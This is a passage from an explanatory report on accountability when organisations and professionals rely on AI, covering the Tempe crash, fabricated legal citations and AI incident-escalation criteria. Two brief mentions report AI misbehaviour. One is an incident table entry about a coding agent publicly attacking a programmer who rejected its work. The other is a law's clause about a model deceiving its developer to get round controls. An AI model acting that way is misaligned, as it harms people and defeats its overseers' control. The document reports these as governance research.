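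People can also have authority that they can't fully use in practice. The agency kept two caseworkers' jobs so that it could decide urgent claims by hand, and two people can handle about 10,000 of the 40,000 claims a year. The head of claims may have the power to take every claim away from the software, but if she did, about three quarters of them would go undecided. The table therefore has a separate row for the director, who can pay for more staff.

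*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) presents a training framework that includes similar arrangements. Its 119 measures came from a single European project on six uses of AI. Under accountability, an organisation should document who owns decisions, approvals and incident response, assign someone to monitor signs of harm, and have a procedure for settling disputes over who is responsible. A measure headed "No gaps" requires it to keep these assignments current through updates, handovers and reorganisations.

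These measures cover succession better than most matrices do. But an organisation could satisfy the ones about assigning responsibility just by writing down names, because none of them requires that the named people have enough time for the work. One of the framework's exercises shows why time matters. In an invented hospital project, software compares its reading of each X-ray with the radiologist's report and flags large discrepancies for a second review. Some of the hospitals are considering reviewing fewer cases, because the second reviews could use up the time they hoped to save. Prégent and Grinbaum's pilot sessions tested the training materials, but not whether the measures prevent harm.

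### The vendor's share

Many experts would partly agree with a deployer who placed the main responsibility further up the supply chain. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts that used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how responsible each of seven groups was for dealing with 24 kinds of risk.

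Developers of general-purpose AI typically received a rating of 4 or 5 for almost every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Deployers received moderate to high ratings for many risks. People affected by AI received 2 or 3 for most risks, although the experts considered this group among the most vulnerable. One participant said they "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

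This is good evidence of what AI risk specialists believe, though those who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than most. It gives the benefits agency less of an excuse than it might seem, because the experts were thinking about risks to whole societies, including cyberattacks, new weapons and extreme concentrations of power. A model's developer can do far more about those than a city office can. But the agency can do far more about a wrongly refused housing claim, because it has the claimant's file, while the developer may not know that the agency exists. The study also combined ability, obligation and causal influence in a single rating, so a lower score for deployers could mean that they can do less or that they ought to do less. Saeri and colleagues warn that responsibility shared among many parties can become an "accountability sink" in which nobody holds it.

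The agency cannot add the vendor's product manager to its list, because she does not work for the agency. Enterprise AI World's *Governing the Agents Before They Govern Us* recommends a named owner for each AI agent inside the organisation and clear contracts with suppliers outside it. The contract should therefore name the vendor's contact and require the vendor to warn the agency within a day and to replace the contact if she leaves. The agency also needs someone to read the warning when it arrives.

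### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the Volvo with its own experimental driving system and put an employee behind the wheel to supervise it. The fullest account is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

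The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds remained, too little to avoid her with the braking Uber allowed. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash, and relied on the operator to brake in those cases. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down about six seconds before the crash. She looked up with one second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

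The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force, and it gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Herzberg had contributed by crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona by supervising the testing of automated vehicles too loosely. It found that Uber had contributed because its procedures for assessing risk were inadequate, it supervised its operators badly, and it did too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

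Uber's test unit had no staff with a background in safety management. According to Fortune (2019), it also had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, and less than five months before the crash it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. A camera filmed the operators, but the company rarely checked the footage.

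Uber had a camera pointed at its operators, so it had evidently considered that they might be inattentive. Streetsblog USA reported that the company later acknowledged it had underestimated how hard the operators' job would be. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, began monitoring attention in real time, and made the Volvo's safety systems available again.

Uber had given the operator the task of stepping in if the car failed to react to a pedestrian. She had the authority to take the wheel and, if she was watching, a few seconds to do it. But it was also foreseeable that an operator working alone might stop watching, and there is no sign that anyone at Uber had both the task of checking for this and the time to do it.

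Prosecutors charged the operator but no Uber manager. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the human closest to it can absorb the blame, which protects the system's reputation and the people who designed it. Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators believed a valve had closed because a light on their panel had gone out, but the light showed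 only that the valve had received the signal to close. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

The Tempe crash fits the idea only in part. The operator had real control during the last few seconds, and no design decision at Uber made her watch television. But she had no control over whether a second person sat in the car, whether anybody reviewed the footage, or whether the Volvo could brake on its own. She deserved some of the blame, but she was the only person charged for a death that had several other preventable causes, so she also took blame that belonged to other people.

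No single culprit explains the Tempe crash, but the safety board, which by law does not assign blame, identified particular decisions that made it more likely. Particular people at Uber must have made those decisions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* treats the difficulty of naming a single culprit as the sign of a profound shift, and urges leaders to build shared narratives instead of assigning blame. An organisation that moves straight to a shared narrative may never find out who made the decisions, or who should decide differently next time.

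### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Something like a crumple zone can form in a bank branch without any accident. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used. In hospitals, doctors made the decisions with advice from the systems, but in banks an automated system approved or refused loans and staff had to explain its decisions to customers. One loan officer saw two friends in very similar circumstances get opposite decisions, and could offer the one who was refused little more than an apology. Others described customers whose bankruptcies followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster. The staff thought the system had missed this context, but they had few ways to get the system to consider it.

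Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record" and describe the problem as an asymmetry between accountability and authority. The asymmetry also appeared, less obviously, among people whose work was scheduled or guided by AI. A recruiting director could reject the system's recommendation but would then have to justify the choice to colleagues, while nobody had to justify agreeing with it. Formal authority to overrule a system is less useful when each use of it brings this awkwardness.

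Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these situations are. Each arrangement also came mostly from one industry, so some of the loan officers' frustration may come from banking itself, where branch staff delivered head office's refusals long before machine learning. However, a *Harvard Business Review* study described in SmarterArticles' blog post *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) offers some support for the interview findings. The study followed workers in banking, recruitment and biotechnology over several years and found that employers expected them to defend AI decisions they had not made.

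Lee and colleagues recommend that, before deployment, organisations ask where the AI sits in the chain of decisions, who will have to answer for its outputs, and what those people will need. At the benefits agency, the caseworker at the counter answers to refused claimants. She needs a reason for the refusal that she can repeat to the claimant, and a way to send the file back when the reason is wrong. If she has neither, she has to handle complaints about decisions she can't explain or send back for correction.

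### An owner or a scapegoat

The usual advice is to name one owner. In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether governance that treats AI agents as autonomous decision-makers will fail. SmarterArticles reports that 72 per cent of the 29 who responded agreed it will. Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed, and Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought treating agents this way might be fine when little is at stake. The organisers recommended naming an accountable human for every decision and governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it.

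SmarterArticles points out that naming a responsible person is much easier than governing a system well. An organisation may therefore follow only the first recommendation and name the nearest employee who signed a form. The panel's vote does not help with this, because a person can be certain that an AI agent is not responsible without knowing which human is.

There are still good reasons to name somebody. An article on AIhub observes that when people explain a failure as the system's "autonomous behaviour", the inquiry tends to stop before anyone asks who gave the system its permissions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports growing evidence that people feel less responsible for decisions they make with AI support. Naming an owner also differs from finding a scapegoat after a harm, because the director can hold the owner to account before any harm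 occurs.

Whether the owner of a risk is a scapegoat depends on what she could have done to prevent the failure. One way to check is to list the measures that would have prevented it and ask who could have taken or ordered each one. In Tempe, the operator could have watched the road, but only managers could have restored the second operator, checked the footage or left the Volvo's automatic emergency braking on. An organisation that names the operator as owner of the whole risk sets her up to be blamed for decisions only managers could make. If it makes her responsible for watching the road and names a manager for each of the other measures, each person answers for something within their power.

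The recommendation to name a human for every decision needs the same care. Suppose one full-time caseworker signs all 8,000 of the benefits agency's refusals in a year. Even if she does nothing else, she has about twelve minutes for each file, and reading one properly takes twenty. Her signature would make her answerable for mistakes she had no time to find. It would be fairer to name the head of claims as the person responsible for the checking process, since the head of claims can decide how many refusals the office reads and take some claims away from the software.

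The head of claims should agree to this before the launch, when she can still ask for what she needs. If she asks for the 33 hours a month and the finance director refuses, the agency should write the finance director's name beside the part of the risk that those hours would have covered. Seeing the entry may persuade the finance director to approve the hours. If it doesn't, the head of claims still answers for what she can do without them, such as reading a smaller sample and reporting what it shows.

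## What professionals owe when they work with AI

The agency gave the head of claims her responsibilities and can change them. A lawyer it employs to defend its refusals in court also has duties that the agency did not create and cannot remove. For example, the lawyer may not mislead the judge, even if the director says to. Professional duties like this come with membership of a profession and are owed to clients, patients, courts or the public as well as to an employer. A regulator can often take away the licence of someone who neglects them.

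Nearly every US state bases its rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Under Rule 5.2, a lawyer who breaks the rules on someone else's orders has still broken them. The only exception is for a junior lawyer who follows a supervisor's reasonable answer to a question that could fairly go either way. For example, a junior may accept a partner's view that an old case still applies, but may not skip checking that the case exists because the partner says there is no need.

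Professionals who work with AI have five duties: to be competent with the tool, check its output, supervise others who use it, tell the client, and refuse or report when something is wrong. Lawyers, doctors and engineers all have some version of these duties, but the bodies that enforce them differ in power. A court or a medical board can end a career, while the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals, can only expel a member, and most programmers are not members. American states license engineers, but many exempt those who work for manufacturers.

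### Competence with the tool

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the existing rules to generative AI. Lawyers need not be experts, but they must reasonably understand what the particular tool can and cannot do, and keep that understanding current. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, also said in 2024 that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding properly to its recommendations, and should be able to give reasons for following or rejecting them. The ACM's 2018 code is stricter about machine learning. If computing professionals cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should keep reassessing it while it is in use, or not deploy it.

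A doctor's competence in using an AI model sometimes depends on whether her hospital has tested it and told her the result. To respond sensibly to the first Epic sepsis model, for example, a doctor needed to know that only about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis, and a single doctor on a ward had no practical way to calculate that figure.

### Checking the output

The leading English judgment is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, a trainee barrister acting for a man who needed housing cited five cases that do not exist. She denied using AI to find them, but never gave the court a coherent explanation. In the other, the papers contained 45 citations, 18 of them to non-existent cases, and one of the invented decisions bore the name of the judge who was considering the application. The solicitor had relied on research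 his client had done with public AI tools.

The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' collection of judgments, before relying on them. The same goes for lawyers who rely on somebody else's research. The court did not think it helped much to instruct the tool to answer only when it is sure. The check has to be independent of the tool. The lawyer in *Mata v Avianca*, a 2023 American case, made no such check. When the court ordered him to produce cases that nobody could find, he asked ChatGPT to summarise them and sent the court excerpts.

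How much checking is enough depends on the task. In the ABA's example, a lawyer who has a tool summarise a large number of contracts need not reread them all if she has compared its summaries with a sample of the originals and found them accurate. Checking only a sample would be a poor rule for citations in a brief, because a single false one misleads the court and each takes only minutes to look up.

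Engineers often have to check AI-generated designs as well as text. In 2024 the ethics board of America's National Society of Professional Engineers considered the case of an engineer who had used AI for both a report and design documents. He checked the report carefully but only skimmed the designs, which left out safety features that local rules required. The board found that he had failed to keep proper control of the designs.

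### Counting the invented cases

Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held 690 cases in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the quarterly count has been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better AI models for most of the decline, and thinks the total is small, all things considered.

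The decline may be smaller than it looks. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. That is 254 more than the database held two weeks before the end of 2025, so many of the older cases were probably added late. If recent cases are added equally late, the counts for the latest quarters will rise.

The database also covers only part of the problem. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it leaves out mere allegations and does not try to cover every fake citation. A separate British count, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 in October but includes suspected cases.

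Scientific papers, unlike court filings, have no opposing lawyer with a reason to look up their citations. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were invented. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them.

Invented cases are also easier to detect than false descriptions of real ones. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court in January 2026 that their opponents' brief contained made-up quotations. The lawyer who signed the brief admitted using AI and filed a corrected version the next day. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. Searching for the case names would not have revealed the errors, because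 the cases were real.

### What the sanctions punish

On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had cited four non-existent cases. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that when a federal court asked for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four cases. She admitted using AI only when the judge questioned her at a hearing. The invented cases explain only part of the penalty, because her other violations included neglecting clients. Two of those clients, a couple, had won a 625,000-dollar malpractice judgment against her.

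Other heavy penalties followed evasion. The Board of Immigration Appeals suspended a lawyer for six months, matching a federal court's suspension, for a brief with invented material and for false statements about how he had used AI (Mullane (2026), in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*). In New York, a judge ended a lawyer's case and ordered him to pay nearly 39,000 dollars to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations, after he gave them the "runaround" over payment, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The largest such penalty in Canada is 31,150 dollars in costs, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

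Lawyers who admit their errors tend to fare better. The Delaware lawyer in *Leiske*, who eventually accepted full responsibility, had to pay $2,500. These cases are too few to prove a rule, but the High Court lists an immediate, full and truthful explanation among the factors that affect its response. That gives lawyers a good reason to report an error as soon as they find it.

### Supervising other people's work

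Lawyers remain answerable for work they delegate. The Delaware lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without looking at the citations himself. He at first blamed an oversight in the paralegal's check.

The English housing case shows how a court can separate a supervisor's failure from a subordinate's. The Haringey Law Centre, a charity where a paralegal worked under a solicitor, had instructed the barrister. When the council wrote that it could not find the five cases, the paralegal forwarded the letter to the barrister, asked her several times for copies, and kept the solicitor informed. The barrister drafted a reply that dismissed the errors as "cosmetic". The solicitor told the paralegal to change "me" to "we" and send it.

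The High Court found that the paralegal was not at fault, and referred the solicitor to his regulator. The court accepted his lawyer's point that the charity was overstretched, but suggested that professional standards matter even more when clients are vulnerable. The decision is less harsh than it seems for somebody with a huge caseload, because the solicitor did not need much time. Once he had the council's letter, anyone in the office could have typed five case names into a free database.

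A Delaware federal judge was more lenient about time pressure. The judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief that cited invented authorities, but fined only two of them, by 3,000 dollars. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

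### Telling the client

Under Opinion 512, a lawyer must tell a client about AI use if the client asks, or if the tool's output will influence an important decision in the case. The lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from what its users enter, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. The opinion also allows a lawyer who bills by the hour to charge for the time spent instructing a tool to draft a document and reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved.

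The American Medical Association thinks doctors should disclose and document AI use that directly affects patient care or medical decisions. In England, the Civil Justice Council, an official advisory body, recommended in October 2026 that people declare to the court any use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026).

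Telling clients that AI was used lets them object or ask for a closer check. The professional is still responsible for checking the AI's work, because knowing that software analysed a scan, for example, does not help a patient interpret it.

### Refusing and reporting

Engineers have the most explicit rules about disobeying an employer. The NSPE's code requires them to put the public's safety, health and welfare first. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. If an employer insists on plans that fall below engineering standards, the engineer must refuse to sign them, notify the authorities and withdraw from the project.

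The ACM's code for computing professionals tells members to report signs of risk and to consider going outside the organisation if its leaders do nothing, but it warns that misguided reports can also do harm. The General Medical Council's *Good medical practice* (2024) requires British doctors to raise a concern if inadequate equipment, policies or systems put patients at risk. A lawyer who discovers that she has misstated the law to a court must correct the error, but client confidentiality limits what else she may reveal. Lawyers therefore have the narrowest duty of the three professions to warn outsiders.

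### Deloitte's refund

In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a report it had commissioned from Deloitte for about 440,000 Australian dollars. The report reviewed the government's system for penalising jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that its staff had used a generative AI model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

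In a similar defence, the trainee barrister told the High Court that the legal principles were sound and only the labels were wrong. The court replied that this missed the point entirely. A judge or minister who cannot redo the research uses the references to decide how far to trust it, so invented references make weak research look strong.

Someone at Deloitte put references into the report without opening them, and the firm released it without anyone else opening them. The refund dealt with the firm's failure. Management consultants are not licensed, so Deloitte decided whether any individual was held responsible for the first failure. If the report had been an audit, the accountant who signed it could also have had to answer to a professional body. The refund did not fix the problem across the industry. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI* (Hale,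 2026) described the same problem at another of the big four accounting firms.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

Under professional codes, doctors should use their own judgment, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage them from doing so. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). They asked American adults to imagine being jurors in the trial of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed (652 participants) or lung cancer (682 participants) on a scan, and to decide whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Within each case, the radiologist's mistake was the same, but the role of AI varied at random. The table shows the percentage who sided with the patient.

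| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI flagged the problem and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

When the radiologist missed a problem that the AI had caught, the share of participants who sided against the radiologist was about 17 percentage points higher in the brain-bleed case, and 14 points higher in the cancer case, than when the radiologist used no AI. When the AI missed the problem too, there was no clear difference from using no AI. Among participants told that half of the AI's alerts were false alarms, 49 per cent sided against the radiologist who had dismissed the brain-bleed alert, compared with 73 per cent of those who weren't told. The effect was much smaller in the cancer case.

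An earlier experiment by Kevin Tobia and colleagues, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), gave about 2,000 adults a story in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose and the patient was then harmed. When the AI advised the standard dose, participants judged doctors less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it advised an unusual dose, they were no less harsh on doctors who rejected the advice than on those who accepted it.

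Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, so the percentages would probably differ in a courtroom. The participants also knew that the patient had been harmed, so hindsight may have biased their judgement. Still, a radiologist who hears of these results has a reason to follow up every alert, including those she thinks are false. If half the alerts are false, following up all of them means needless further scans for half the flagged patients, who will seldom sue over them. A hospital can weaken this incentive by recording the tool's false-alarm rate on its own patients, so that her lawyer has a figure to give the jury. It can also have her read each scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. In a 2026 follow-up by the same group, about three quarters of participants faulted a radiologist who had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, but only about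 half faulted one who had read it both before and after.

### Three minutes for each file

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna said the process covered routine, low-cost tests and did not deny anyone care.

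A less extreme insurer might allow its doctors three minutes for each refusal that its AI recommends. A doctor there could sign 160 refusals in an eight-hour day, but if a proper review takes twelve minutes, she could review only 40.

She should first find out whether three minutes is too short. She could take 50 files, decide each one in three minutes, and then read them all fully. If the full reading changes none of her decisions, the limit may be reasonable for files of that type. If it changes eight, she has evidence to take to her manager after ten hours' work. Until the limit changes, she can review 40 files properly and record the other 120 as unreviewed. She must not sign a statement that she has reviewed those 120, because the patients and any later court will rely on it.

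Her refusal to sign forces the insurer either to change the limit or to find another licensed doctor who will put a false statement on record 120 times a day. Finding another doctor becomes riskier once her complaint exists in writing. The insurer may still do it, and legal protection for people who report such things is uneven.

### A tool that is right more often than the professional

Suppose a radiologist misjudges 8 per cent of scans and the AI 4 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 scans they will disagree about 114 times. The AI will be right in about 77 of those cases and the radiologist in about 37. Both will misjudge the same scan about three times.

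Patients get 40 wrong results if she always follows the AI and 80 if she always follows her own reading. If she looks again whenever the two disagree, and the second look is right nine times in ten, they get about 15. So her judgement is still useful even though the AI is more accurate on average, but she should not treat her first impression as final. The second look has to be right in more than two thirds of disagreements for patients to do better than if she always followed the AI.

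Her most valuable contribution is information that the AI lacks. She may know from an old scan that the suspicious shadow is a scar. If she has no such reason to doubt the AI's result and no colleague to ask, she should usually accept it. In practice, she and the AI tend to misread the same difficult scans, so they will disagree less often and catching their disagreements will bring less benefit.

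An accurate tool also changes whether working without it counts as competent. A radiologist who refuses to consult an AI that makes half as many mistakes as they do is in much the same position as the tug owner who did without a radio.

### A decision without visible reasons

For decades, doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder by relying on trials showing that it helps patients, without a settled explanation of how it works. The philosopher Alex John London used such examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue that accuracy shown by testing can matter more than an explanation. On this view, a doctor may follow an AI she cannot interpret if tests have shown it to be accurate for patients like hers and she watches for signs that it is wrong about the patient she is treating.

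A lawyer has little need to know why an AI tool suggested a case, because she can read the case herself. An engineer can recalculate the load on a beam whether a person or an AI tool proposed its size. If she cannot verify the design by this or a similar check, she should not sign it.

The argument from lithium does not extend to decisions for which people are owed a reason. A patient mainly wants the treatment to work, but someone refused a benefit needs to know which fact counted against her so that she can contest it. Being told that the software is 98 per cent accurate doesn't help her do that. A caseworker can still use the software to pick out doubtful claims, but should refuse a claim only if she finds a ground for refusal in the file and the rules. The software's explanation of its result can help her search, but she must check it like any other output, since a plausible reason may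 not be the one that produced the result.

### Whether personal duty lets employers off

Critics of personal duty can point to *Leiske*, in which the lawyer paid 2,500 dollars and his firm paid nothing. Brinsa recounts that the firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The judge treated this as exceptional and relieved the firm of joint responsibility. An employer could conclude that the cheapest protection is a policy, a training course and an employee to blame, which is how a moral crumple zone forms.

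Professional rules place duties on employers, or at least on the people who run them. Under the ABA's Rule 5.1, partners must make reasonable efforts to ensure that their firm has measures to keep its lawyers within the rules. A partner who orders a breach, or learns of one in time to limit the damage and does nothing, is also responsible for it. In *Ayinde*, the High Court said that publishing guidance had not been enough. It called on managing partners and heads of chambers to take "practical and effective measures" and warned that it would ask in future cases whether they had done so. The solicitors' regulator in England can discipline firms directly, whereas most American states discipline only individual lawyers.

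Under AMA policy, an organisation should bear all the liability when it requires doctors to use an AI system and this prevents them from reducing the risk. That is fair to a doctor who cannot override the system, but would be too generous to one who could see an obvious mistake and let it through.

Sparing a firm from punishment because it trained its staff encourages other firms to train theirs. The risk is that courts will look only at the policy and the attendance list. They could also ask whether anyone at the firm ever checked the citations in a randomly chosen filing, and whether staff had enough time to follow the policy. At the insurer, the doctor would be accountable for each statement she signs, and the managers for the three-minute limit they set.

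## Which signals should trigger escalation

If the insurer's doctor rereads 50 files and changes eight of her decisions, she has something definite to take to her manager. Escalation means passing a concern to someone with the authority to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. An instruction to "raise any concerns" leaves each employee to guess what counts as a concern, whom to tell and how long to wait for a reply. An escalation path settles these points in advance. It has five parts:

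- a signal, which is something people can observe, such as the number of mistakes in a sample;
- a threshold, the level at which somebody must pass the signal on;
- a recipient with the authority to act;
- a deadline for the recipient's decision;
- a fallback for when nobody answers.

At the benefits agency, a caseworker reads 100 refusals a month and counts the wrongful ones. If she finds more than an agreed number, she tells the head of claims that day. The head of claims has two working days to return the affected type of claim to caseworkers or to write down why she won't. If she does neither, the warning goes to the director.

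People who design escalation paths tend to assume that the recipient will respond, so they can easily forget to include a fallback. At the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, managers received warnings about contamination that never reached the board. A rule that sent every unanswered warning to the directors after a week would at least have given them the chance to act.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

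Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up a set of escalation criteria for AI and tried them on real incidents. The criteria help governments decide when an incident needs an international response, but many of the difficulties also arise inside a single organisation. An assessor works through eight questions:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude this field, as they often do for military uses?
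3. Is it a type of incident that always calls for immediate escalation? These are AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer's loss of control over its system.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that they should count as one?
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale of severity?
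6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

There are three possible results. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed.

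| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-linked hackers used an AI coding tool to spy on infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Thousands of users made sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A network of websites seeded AI training data with Russian propaganda | Escalate |
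| A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later attacked a school | Discard |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role, and less well for harms that build up over time. A single deepfake might score 2 or 3 for severity. The deepfakes reached the threshold only when the assessors counted them together, and even then the scoring is debatable. Gomez and colleagues also report that, under a strict reading of the scale's numerical descriptions, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category.

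The ricin case shows a different weakness, which is that a missing fact can prevent escalation under the one criterion designed for acting on incomplete evidence. Help with a chemical or biological weapon is supposed to trigger escalation at once, whether or not anyone has been hurt. But the question about causes comes first, and nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. An organisation with similar rules could leave a serious suspicion as "unconfirmed" instead of investigating it.

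Ten incidents are too few to show how often such criteria fail. The same people designed the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, and Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might have judged some of them differently. The test is more useful for finding gaps, which a single clear example can reveal.

### Four faults in the EU and California rules

Gomez and colleagues found four faults in the incident-reporting rules of the EU's AI Act and of SB 53, a 2025 California law for developers of the most advanced models. Neither set of rules covers when the benefits agency should warn its own director, but a deployer that writes its own escalation rules can easily repeat the same faults.

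Both laws mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights becomes a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. By then the thief may have had the model for months. Gomez and colleagues identify one exception in SB 53, which makes it reportable for a model to deceive its developer to get round controls, even without confirmed harm.

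The laws also treat each incident separately. At the peak of the Grok episode, Grok produced about 6,700 images an hour. An official who assessed them one by one could find that none was a serious incident and miss the problem they posed together.

Some thresholds can't be applied as written. Under the EU AI Act, serious incidents include infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Before a caseworker could use that test, someone would have to list the obligations, decide what infringes each, and describe how an infringement would appear in the agency's records. SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, are easy to check but miss a great deal of serious harm.

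The last fault is that rules built around separate events handle continuing, low-level harms badly. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 500,000 people when it published the figure, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A rule of this kind would either never apply here or apply every day, and would be useless in both cases. The estimate does not show how many of these people ChatGPT made worse, since some would have been ill anyway, so it is more useful as a baseline for noticing change than as a measure of harm.

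Gomez and colleagues trace these faults to the definitions and data that thresholds depend on. A trigger needs an agreed definition of the harm, and applying that definition requires data that somebody holds. The benefits agency could not use a threshold for "unfair refusals" until it had decided what makes a refusal unfair and somebody had read some files.

### Escalating before anyone is hurt

Gomez and colleagues would escalate before any harm is confirmed when three conditions hold together:

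- there is little time in which to intervene;
- severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does;
- no single organisation can see both how the danger develops and the harm that results.

The third condition is the least obvious. A developer may see a user getting help with a poison but never learn what the user did with it, while a hospital may see the victims but not the conversation. If each waits until it has all the facts, neither will report anything. Gomez and colleagues also argue for compulsory reporting because developers see most AI hazards first and have the least incentive to report them.

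A wrongly refused claimant who faces eviction on Friday comes close to meeting all three conditions. The agency has only a few days to act, a lost home is hard to get back, and it won't see the landlord's letter unless she brings it. That is a good reason to let the duty caseworker approve payment the same day instead of waiting for the monthly sample.

The second condition seems too strict, though. Gas companies send an engineer when someone reports a smell of gas, even though most reports do not end in an explosion, because a visit costs very little compared with a destroyed house. The probability that justifies escalation should depend on the size of the harm and the burden of responding, as in the Hand formula. A low probability can justify a second look at a file, but perhaps not sending armed police to somebody's home.

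### Smallpox cases and bank outages

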